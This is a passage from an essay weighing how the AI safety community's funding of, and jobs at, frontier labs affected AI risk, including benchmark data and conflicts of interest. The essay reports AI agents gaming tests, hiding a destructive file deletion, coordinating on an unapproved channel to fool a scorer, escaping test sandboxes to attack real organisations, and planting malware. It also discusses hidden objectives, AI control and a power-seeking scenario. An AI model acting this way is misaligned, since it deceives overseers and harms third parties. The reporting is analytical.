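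Governments can also do this work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for forbidden actions in its hacking tests and warned that the monitor might miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for cheating and had people check each successful case.

Developers have an advantage over outsiders on safety questions that depend on how a model was trained or what is happening inside it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The test was artificial, because Anthropic had planted the objective and the teams knew there was something to find. But it is good evidence that outsiders can miss problems if a company doesn't give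 them that access.

Such experiments don't always require a frontier lab. Researchers elsewhere can now train open-weight models and examine their internals. Redwood, an independent group, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. But outsiders had fewer good models to study in 2020, and they still can't see how a company trained its newest model.

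Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a similar history. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for its most detailed form, did early research at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. DeepMind also has a strong team. Without Anthropic, Olah would probably have continued this work elsewhere, perhaps with fewer colleagues. The field depended more on him and a few others than on any one lab.

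### How the models compare

If the labs' safety work is effective, their models should behave better than those of other developers. Gray Swan tests this by measuring reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

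| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

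OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the gap between Claude and the best Gemini model could be partly chance. The gap between Claude and Grok is far too large to be explained that way.

The results for Google make it harder to credit the labs' founders or their links with the safety community for low cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. That gap of about 55 percentage points is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. Both Gemini models came from DeepMind, with the same founders and history of support, so how Google trained each model must matter a great deal. Cheating rates also vary widely among Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than Gemini 4 Neon, and more than three times as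 often as its own successor.

Differences this large between one company's models suggest that a developer can reduce cheating quickly if it tries. This is encouraging for safety, but it also means that a company not especially worried about catastrophe could probably catch up within one or two model generations.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. A low cheating score may not mean that a model is honest. Karnofsky warns that training a model not to cheat could instead make it better at hiding its cheating, though he thinks today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to notice.

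OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated in AISI's hacking tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, an article by The Next Web, reports that all five models tested were from these two companies. When asked afterwards about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### The break-ins of 2026

About 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the July 2026 escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They were supposed to work separately, according to Faisal, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

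More cases came out on August 5. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. One agent invented identities to plant malware, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed two more escapes of its own the same day.

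Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins during its own tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

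These incidents are strong evidence that the safety-minded labs can't reliably control their models, even in tests they set up themselves. They are much weaker evidence that these labs are worse than others, because a company that runs fewer hacking tests will have fewer accidents to report, and Meta's and Google's models also entered other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published the details, which gave politicians and other developers the kind of evidence Karnofsky hoped for, but part of what they reported was that their own precautions had failed.

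### Careful labs and careless ones

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, objected that the least careful company might determine what happens. If one developer builds an AI that tries to seize power, the care taken by three others may not help much. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can also try one model after another until one provides the help.

Karnofsky replied that good measures would spread, and that a world with some careless developers could still be much safer than one where every developer is careless. He pointed out that criminals have fewer rules than the police, but societies usually keep order because criminals have only a minority of the resources. He expects the same if most of the powerful AIs are reasonably well behaved and can help detect and stop the rest. He accepts that this could go wrong, especially if recklessness lets one company get far ahead. Yudkowsky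 and others who think alignment is extremely difficult would say that a few shared safety measures fall far short of what is needed.

Karnofsky's argument is stronger for AI takeover than for biological weapons. A dangerous AI may have to compete with many others, but a terrorist needs help from only one model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. If Chinese open-weight models stay as close behind the leading models as they are now, a filter on Claude or GPT may delay a determined user by only a few months. The delay is still useful if governments use it to prepare, and many less capable people would give up.

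### Would customers have demanded it anyway?

A sceptic can argue that the labs would have done most of this work for money. Businesses don't want agents that delete their files or lie about finishing a job, and they want to know why a model made a decision. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified them, but the site's AI classifier rated about a fifth as significant or severe.

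Customers can't easily solve the problem themselves, either. Kouremetis reports that when the security firm told models not to cheat and warned them that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Customers therefore have good reason to demand better training from the developers. The business of selling agents may explain OpenAI's low score in Gray Swan's test as much as fear of catastrophe does.

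But this demand hasn't been enough to fix every model. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, sold in the same market as GPT-6.2 Astra, both cheated in more than half of their runs. Companies can evidently sell a cheap or capable model even if it often cheats.

Customers also respond only to problems they can see. Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Customers would be happy with such a model and would have no reason to pay anyone to investigate it. Few would pay for research on whether someone had secretly trained a model to obey a particular person, either. Both kinds of research depend much more on people who worry about catastrophe itself, or on governments that require companies to do the work.

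The rest of the labs' safety work helped mostly by coming sooner, which also let other researchers build on it sooner. Even a head start of a year or two could be very valuable if dangerous AI arrives during that time.

The earliest safety work at the labs probably had little direct effect on the risk. Karnofsky says that almost nothing people did until a few years ago had any, because the models were too weak to be dangerous or even very interesting to study. His example is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, which he thinks no longer matters. The main benefit of those years was that a group of researchers already knew the subject when better models arrived.

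If the community had refused to work with the labs, many of the safety researchers who joined them would still have studied AI safety. Some would have gone to groups like Redwood and METR, which might have grown faster. But the researchers would have had weaker models to study, less computing power and less chance of getting a company to use their findings. The labs would have hired other people to make their products reliable, and probably fewer people to look for dangers that customers couldn't see.

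## What have the labs' money and jobs done to the safety community's independence?

Shares in the labs could soon pay for far more safety work than the community has ever been able to afford. They also give many of the people who assess the labs a reason to judge them leniently. These conflicts of interest are easy to document but much harder to link to a change in anyone's position. The clearest harm came from agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the companies.

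### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, gives much of his money to work on AI risk. A large part of it goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which granted $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He says about half of his giving is not included in those figures.

It is unclear how much of this money came from AI companies. Tallinn said the price of cryptocurrency was one of the limits on his giving, so some of the money evidently came from cryptocurrency. His fund's 1% of DeepMind would have brought in only about $6.6 million when Google bought the company. His Anthropic shares are probably worth far more, but they were hard to sell while the company was private.

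His case for investing is that AI shares pay best when donations to safety are most needed. Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest now and give away later. AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if it advances quickly. An ordinary investment doubles either way. AI shares quadruple if progress is fast and become worthless if it is slow, so on average both investments grow to $2 million. If $1 million does one unit of good when progress is slow, the totals are:

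> ordinary investment = (½ × 2 × 3) + (½ × 2 × 1) = 4
>
> AI shares = (½ × 4 × 3) + (½ × 0 × 1) = 6

In this invented example, the AI shares do 50% more good than the ordinary investment if the donor can sell them in time. If the chance of that is below two in three, the ordinary investment is better. The example leaves out any harm that investing in AI does by speeding up its development.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its shares much easier to sell, though not immediately. Most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). For anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, that wait is a significant part of the time left before it arrives.

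### The Anthropic windfall

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. People on the EA Forum have valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. That figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which assumed that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. The arithmetic is right apart from some rounding, but the figure is badly out of date because each founder now owns only about 1.4% and the company is worth far more.

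The founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares between them, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the closing price on November 23, the pledge was worth:

> 1.69 billion shares × $87.64 × 80% ≈ $118 billion

In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge's value therefore rose more than fivefold in ten months and could fall just as quickly.

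The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give the money or to whom. Amodei explained the pledge in a January essay by citing his concern that AI would concentrate wealth in too few hands. Money given for that reason may go to poor people or displaced workers rather than to research on catastrophic risk.

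Other gifts are harder to withdraw. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion at a share price of $95.

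At the November 23 share price, the staff's pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $70 billion. If 1% of that went to independent safety work, the $700 million would transform the field, since it is more than twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by 2023. But nobody has promised that 1%. The Public Benefit Fund may give money directly to particular groups of people, and one founder plans to donate to a government savings programme for American children, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

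The largest early investment in Anthropic will not pay for any safety work. FTX bought its shares for $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors. The headline's $117.6 billion figure does not account for the new shares Anthropic issued after 2024, which would have reduced FTX's percentage of the company.

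The later gains went to whoever bought the shares from the estate. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, and others bought at fire-sale prices (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). Another buyer, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, paid $50 million for a stake he now values at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Most of Anthropic's early funding therefore earned nothing for the cause Bankman-Fried said he supported.

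### Owning part of what you judge

For several years, Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of the funding for AI safety, also held shares in Anthropic. During that time Open Philanthropy, which he funded, was paying many of the people who assessed the labs. In 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The transfer removed their private interest in the company's success, but it did not remove the conflict entirely, because the nonprofit has more to give away when the share price rises.

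When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company when his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, because an employee who decides in favour of safety could lose a lot of money. He accepted the shares anyway, at least for the time being, partly so that he could donate more, but also for financial security, his family and the freedom to pay for his own projects.

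Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that they rarely thought about their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought their colleagues' opinions and their secure, respected job put much more pressure on their judgement. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. That is true, and it means that asking employees how they feel can't settle what influences their judgement.

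The windfall can also influence people who own no shares. A 2026 forum post advised charities that wanted some of the labs' new wealth to win over the evaluators and donors whom lab staff already trust. The post estimated that giving from the leading American AI companies would total $37 billion or more in the following year, a figure separate from the older one for the founders' pledge. A charity that follows this advice has a reason not to campaign against Anthropic.

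Another writer on the forum predicted that donors who share an employer, friends, advisers and a financial interest will agree closely enough to shape which safety groups get money. A commenter replied that drug company staff often give to groups that criticise the industry, and that some Anthropic employees might fund campaigners for a pause. The prediction is still untested, because most Anthropic employees could not sell or give away the bulk of their shares when the company went public. The British government's AI Security Institute and foundations with no special interest in Anthropic also fund some safety work, which limits how much any one group of donors can shape it.

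### Family and friends

The best-known conflict of interest involving family is Holden Karnofsky's. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If the founders' shares are roughly equal, hers were worth about $21 billion on November 23, before her pledge. According to Remmelt Ellen, Karnofsky also advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic.

In 2023 Karnofsky was considering how to help develop safety standards for AI companies. He wrote that he might only advise, without formal power, or might decide that his conflict of interest ruled out the work altogether. He pointed out that AI companies' employees would take part despite having a more direct conflict than his. He did help devise the scaling policies that year. He later joined Anthropic and argued for the revision that removed its promise to pause.

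He disclosed the marriage, and his reasons for the revision may have been good. But he helped write the rule, had a fortune at stake in the company it was meant to restrain, and then argued for loosening it. That is a problem because an outsider can't tell whether someone without that interest would have reached the same conclusion.

In 2025, Zach Robinson headed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, and sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a trustee, he could not profit from the company's success, but he had a formal part in governing it while effective altruists were arguing about whether to work for it or oppose it. By October 2026 he was no longer a trustee.

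The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money. One critic on the forum applied this to Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was untrustworthy on AI safety, though probably still good on other causes. Conflicts from friendship are also harder to resolve, because a donor can move shares to a nonprofit but has no similar remedy for friendships of fifteen years.

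### Where the jobs are

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers increasingly work for AI companies or for nonprofits with more money than universities. A researcher who wants to study the newest models therefore has few possible employers, and three of the largest are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs whose safety is in question. One forum participant wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was offering around $550,000 a year to mid-level engineers and researchers.

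Carlsmith published unusually detailed reasons for going to Anthropic. He thought helping to decide how Claude should behave might be the most useful thing he could do. He had also written about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see what it was like. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, because a frontier lab can do useful things that nobody else can, such as showing how to test for danger and sharing convincing evidence of it. He felt worse about AI development when he imagined it without Anthropic.

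He was less certain of this than he would have liked, and said it wouldn't settle the matter anyway. He thought safety researchers could do good inside a company that does harm, so the matter depended on what his own work there would achieve.

Carlsmith also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the community's talent. If most experts work in one place, they may come to think alike, and their friends elsewhere may become less willing to criticise the company. He accepted that his own move to the company would make this slightly worse.

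Jobs can also keep people quiet. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, gave people at AI companies the option of signing a 2025 statement against superintelligence on the condition that a certain number of their colleagues signed too, because some feared the consequences of signing alone. Someone at one of the top companies had told him they would have signed if they had not feared for their career.

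### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their shares, and released most of them from the agreement.

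Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His case suggests how much other former employees stood to lose by speaking out, and why outsiders heard so little from them before 2024.

Anthropic had used similar agreements on a smaller scale. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, confirmed on LessWrong that some departing employees had agreed not to criticise the company in return for severance pay. He said that the agreements conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

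Between 2019 and 2024, while donors, career advisers and job applicants were deciding how far to trust OpenAI, these agreements legally barred some of the people who knew it best from saying what they thought of it. Their silence made OpenAI look safer than it otherwise would have. Nobody knows by how much, because some former employees had nothing bad to report.

### The Situational Awareness fund

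In 2026 one hedge fund combined several of these conflicts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, named it Situational Awareness after his 2024 essay, in which he argued that the United States must build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before China does. The fund held a stake in Anthropic and shares in other AI companies. Carl Shulman, who once worked for MIRI and co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, also has ties to the fund.

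The dispute began when the fund put $500 million into a start-up that aims to manufacture chips. Wei Dai thought the fund's other investments might have an innocent explanation. If a fund buys shares in a large public company from another shareholder, the company gets no new money, and private labs such as Anthropic could have found other investors. But $500 million for a new hardware company pays directly for more chips, and Dai found it hard to see how that wouldn't speed up AI.

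Yudkowsky had blamed effective altruists for this kind of behaviour. Dai objected that Shulman had been a prominent member of Yudkowsky's own institute and of the rationalist community before he became associated with effective altruism, so Yudkowsky was making a self-serving distinction. Yudkowsky then publicly acknowledged the connection. Another participant thought the distinction was fair because Shulman's thinking had differed from Yudkowsky's for more than a decade.

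In July Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund lost most of its value and sold its portfolio to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. It soon made a $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was investigating, according to *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026). *nightsky81's Shortform* (nightsky81, 2026), on LessWrong, pointed to a CNBC report that Aschenbrenner was engaged to Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff. It was unclear whether the fund still owned its stake in Anthropic.

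The fund clearly gives some people from the safety community a large financial interest in fast progress, but it is poor evidence that money changed their minds. Aschenbrenner had already argued for beating China in the essay, and Dai was guessing Shulman's opinions from what the fund bought.

### Credibility with outsiders

Being close to the labs also makes the community's warnings easier to dismiss. One forum participant wrote that people very commonly assume AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favoured it.

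Another forum participant explained that this is hard to answer because, once a lawmaker learns that a movement's supporters own a large stake in one company, the movement has to prove that its proposals are not designed to help that company. That is difficult in such a technical field, and rivals like OpenAI have every reason to keep raising the subject. He said he would not treat effective altruists as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Moskovitz's software company, Asana, either.

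In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards with politicians of both parties. The money may help pass laws that reduce catastrophic risk, but it also means that lawmakers who hear from the group are hearing partly from a frontier lab.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A few weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still race until it gets one, but a sceptical politician could fairly ask which position to believe.

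Anthropic has also tried to distance itself somewhat from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term a bit outdated. Forum members objected, pointing out that she is married to Karnofsky and that her brother was the 43rd person to sign a well-known effective altruist pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. One wrote that such evasiveness made them less confident that the company would be honest when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee replied that the published quotes were misleading and that many of their colleagues were effective altruists.

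The confusion affects both sides. In *sieberozendal's shortform*, a forum member writes that outsiders are understandably confused about the relationship between effective altruism and Anthropic. Still, the accusations didn't stop California and New York from passing AI safety laws, so enough lawmakers there either trusted the warnings or had their own reasons to act.

### Have positions changed?

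If money and jobs have shifted people's opinions, those with ties to the labs should be less willing to support a pause or binding limits. The public statements on AI risk give some idea of whether they are.

| Statement | What it asked for | Lab leaders | Lab employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause | Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not sign | Not organised as a group |
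| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, but no specific limits | Amodei, Hassabis and Altman signed | Many signed |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Tegmark invited every head of a US frontier lab; none signed | Several signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government support for ways to slow AI research | Four endorsed slower development in September | More than a thousand signed |

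The labs' leaders readily said that AI was dangerous, but until 2026 they did not support proposals that would have stopped them from building it, as you would expect if they had a conflict of interest. Their employees were more willing to support limits, even though many of them own shares too. By the autumn of 2026, when the leaders had more money at stake than ever, they had also moved towards supporting limits.

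One forum member concluded that most of the money and power in effective altruism was on the side of racing to superintelligence. Someone else then polled the forum, and 39 people answered. Of these, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if AI reached some threshold, 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The first member replied that nobody from Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours and no large donor had taken part. Most ordinary members may favour a pause while the people with money and influence do not, but a poll of 39 volunteers is far too small to show this.

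Even a large and reliable difference between the two groups would not prove that ties to the labs change people's opinions, because people who think a careful lab can reduce the risk are more likely to work for one than people who want to shut the labs down. Following the same people over time would give better evidence, but only a few have left enough of a record.

Karnofsky's doubts about building a careful lab faded after ChatGPT came out, which moved his opinion toward his financial interest. But he still had those doubts in mid-2022, at least a year after he acquired that interest, and the reason he gave for changing his mind had nothing to do with money.

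Tallinn is a stronger counterexample, because he was calling for limits on AI in 2023 while he owned part of Anthropic. His published priorities for grants have included liability laws, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. Ellen thought these were too soft and suggested paying for local campaigns against data centres instead. Tallinn thanked him and passed the criticism to the people revising the list. An investor who wanted to protect his shares would have no reason to fund an off-switch. But Tallinn may find it easier to support distant global measures than a campaign against a company he partly owns.

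When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he said the technology it is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He favours a global ban of the right kind, but had not signed the 2025 statement because he was unsure what kind of public support it should require.

Other insiders have criticised their employers, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Alex Turner at Google. An Anthropic employee pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from effective altruists. So the labs' money has not silenced the community, though it may have softened or delayed the criticism.

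Supporters of working with the labs say access makes people better advocates. Someone who has seen how a company trains and tests its models can tell lawmakers which rules would work and warn of dangers that outsiders don't know about. An employee with shares may also persuade colleagues more easily, because they can say that the safer choice will cost them money too.

How much the public gains from this depends on what insiders are allowed to say. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. He can write freely about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he said he would treat any real loss of that freedom as a strong reason to leave. But Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his own work on Claude, which will probably be his main source of information that outsiders lack.

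## How should credit and blame be divided among many contributors?

When several people help to start a lab, each can often truthfully say that it would have started without them. Tallinn says this about Anthropic, and Moskovitz says it about OpenAI. The lab exists because of what they all did, but if every contributor is right, it can look as though nobody is responsible.

We can judge whether the community's support raised the risk by comparing the actual world with one in which the whole community refused to give it. This comparison doesn't require dividing credit or blame among contributors. Dividing them matters when people want to judge one donor or recruit, or when one person is deciding what to do next, and these two purposes need different measures.

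### A lab with two willing funders

Suppose a lab needs its founders and money from at least one of two funders, Ana and Ben, and both fund it. Under a simple counterfactual test, the founders get all the credit because the lab would not exist without them. Ana and Ben each get none because the other would still have funded it, even though the lab would not exist if both had refused.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by imagining that the contributors join one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the credit goes to whoever's arrival makes the lab possible. The Shapley value is a contributor's average over all the orders, and here there are six:

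| Order of joining | Who makes the lab possible |
| --- | --- |
| Founders, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Founders, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, founders, Ben | Founders |
| Ana, Ben, founders | Founders |
| Ben, founders, Ana | Founders |
| Ben, Ana, founders | Founders |

The founders get 4/6, or 2/3. Ana and Ben get 1/6 each.

Sempere (2019) reaches the same numbers in *Shapley values* for an organisation with one job and two equally good applicants. He likes the measure because the shares always add up to the whole result, equal contributors get equal shares, and nobody can claim more by waiting to join last. In his AI example, ten people each copy GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage. By the simple counterfactual, none of them did any harm because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each of them a tenth of the damage.

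That is a sensible way to divide blame afterwards, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone abstained. The lab exists unless both Ana and Ben refuse, so to decide whether to fund it, Ana needs to know how likely Ben is to refuse. If that chance is 10%, her money raises the chance that the lab exists by 10 percentage points, and if it is 90%, by 90 points, but her Shapley value is 1/6 in both cases.

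The gap can be much wider with more funders. If there are ten funders and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/110, or 0.9%. But Ana makes a difference only if the other nine all refuse. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of turning the start-up down, the probability that all nine refuse is 0.9^9, or 39%. For a fashionable start-up that each has a 50% chance of turning down, it is 0.2%.

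Sempere would like people to use Shapley values for decisions as well. He argues that if everyone tried to get the highest Shapley value per dollar, the world would get the most for its money. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells a rescue case by the philosopher Derek Parfit that is a counterexample. A hundred people will die unless you and three others all go to save them. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your Shapley value in the joint rescue is 25 lives, so going alone looks twice as good, but if you do, fifty people are saved instead of a hundred.

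Shapley values also depend on who counts as one contributor. If the two funders, Ana and Ben, count as a single safety community, the community and the founders are both indispensable and get half each, so the funders' combined share rises from a third to a half. If there are seven indispensable founders, each counted separately, the funders' combined share drops to 1/36. Sempere found the same effect for a charity that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children. Its share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he divided the government into ten agencies. So a claim that the community deserves, say, 30% of the blame for a lab depends partly on how we count contributors.

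One participant in a forum discussion recommended using counterfactuals to make decisions and Shapley values to assign credit. That seems about right, and it applies to blame too.

### Effects that add up to more than the whole

Suppose a lab needs a founder, a funder, a chief scientist and someone to introduce them. Without any one of them, there would have been no lab, and AGI would have come 12 months later. Each of the four therefore brought AGI forward by 12 months. Adding these up gives 48 months, four times the lab's actual effect.

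The four separate claims are still correct, and the critic's mistake is to add them together. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The winner would have lost if either of those judges had voted the other way, so each of the two, as well as the winner, is fully responsible for the same victory.

Double counting is easy with the labs because their histories are connected. Someone might blame Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel for everything that followed, including OpenAI, and then blame OpenAI's early researchers for the speed-up from GPT-3. Both judgments could be fair, but adding them together would count the speed-up from GPT-3 twice.

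A different mistake came up when Christiano and Habryka argued about how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. Christiano thought Habryka's way of assigning credit would produce effects far larger than the total to be explained. He said that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the surprising success of transformers had also affected investment, and that all the causes together had to account for 100% of the variance, not 100,000%. He later pointed out, in Habryka's defence, that this limit applies to variances but not to effects.

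Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical swing. Suppose a lab's yearly income depends on four independent coin tosses, each of which adds or subtracts $10 million. Then:

> typical swing = √(10² + 10² + 10² + 10²) = $20 million

Each toss accounts for a quarter of the variance in income but moves income by $10 million, half the typical swing of $20 million. Someone who confuses a quarter of the variance with a quarter of the swing will conclude that each toss moves income by only $5 million. The four effects add up to $40 million, twice the typical swing, even though none of them is exaggerated.

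In Christiano's example, if investment in AI typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion. But no more than four independent causes can each be half as large as the typical swing. Many events could therefore each have made a modest difference to AI, but probably only a few could each have transformed it.

### Counting benefits as broadly as harms

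In 2026 a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* assigned blame very broadly. The commenter wrote that capacity-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, had loosely speaking led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if their founding counted, it had probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka answered that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits the same way. He said the same community had a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and was one of the few places people could turn to for help understanding what was happening. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration of AI, though he also found it quite plausible that the commenter was right. Asya Bergal, who wrote the post, agreed with his reasoning. She thought the world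 would be facing the same risks without the movement, but more blindly and with less time for useful preparation.

The rule is a good one for judging the movement as a whole. But it doesn't follow that a critic of the community's help for the labs has to give that help credit for the whole movement. People could have written books about the danger, run university groups and briefed politicians while refusing to fund or work for OpenAI. Here are some invented figures:

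| World | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| No movement | 20% |
| A movement that warns people but refuses to help the labs | 17% |
| A movement that warns people and helps the labs | 19% |

In this case the movement lowered the risk by one percentage point, but its help for the labs raised the risk by two. Pointing to the good the movement had done would not be a defense of that help, because the question is whether the help itself raised or lowered the risk.

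How far the effects of the community's warnings can be separated from those of its support for the labs is partly a question of fact. The labs' leaders repeated the warnings, and their products made the warnings easier to believe. If the community lowered the risk to 19%, but would have lowered it only to 19.5% had it shunned the labs, then helping them lowered the risk by half a percentage point. The warnings probably also encouraged people like Musk to start labs. Refusing to help the labs would not have prevented that, so critics should attribute it to the warnings, not the support.

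Habryka thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. He roughly judges a programme by whether it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand AI accurately. Bergal also recommends judging each programme by its effect on a particular group of people.

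MATS, one such programme, pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to a comment on Bergal's post, eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities. Another commenter argued that even a far worse ratio could be good. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven.

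But a better ratio doesn't guarantee lower risk, because those 500 extra capabilities researchers may also bring dangerous AI closer. Counting researchers also ignores that a few of them have far more influence than the rest, as Amodei did at OpenAI. Both problems are much smaller than that of deciding who was responsible for DeepMind, and a funder can decide whether to support MATS without settling that question.

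### Judging a policy instead of an act

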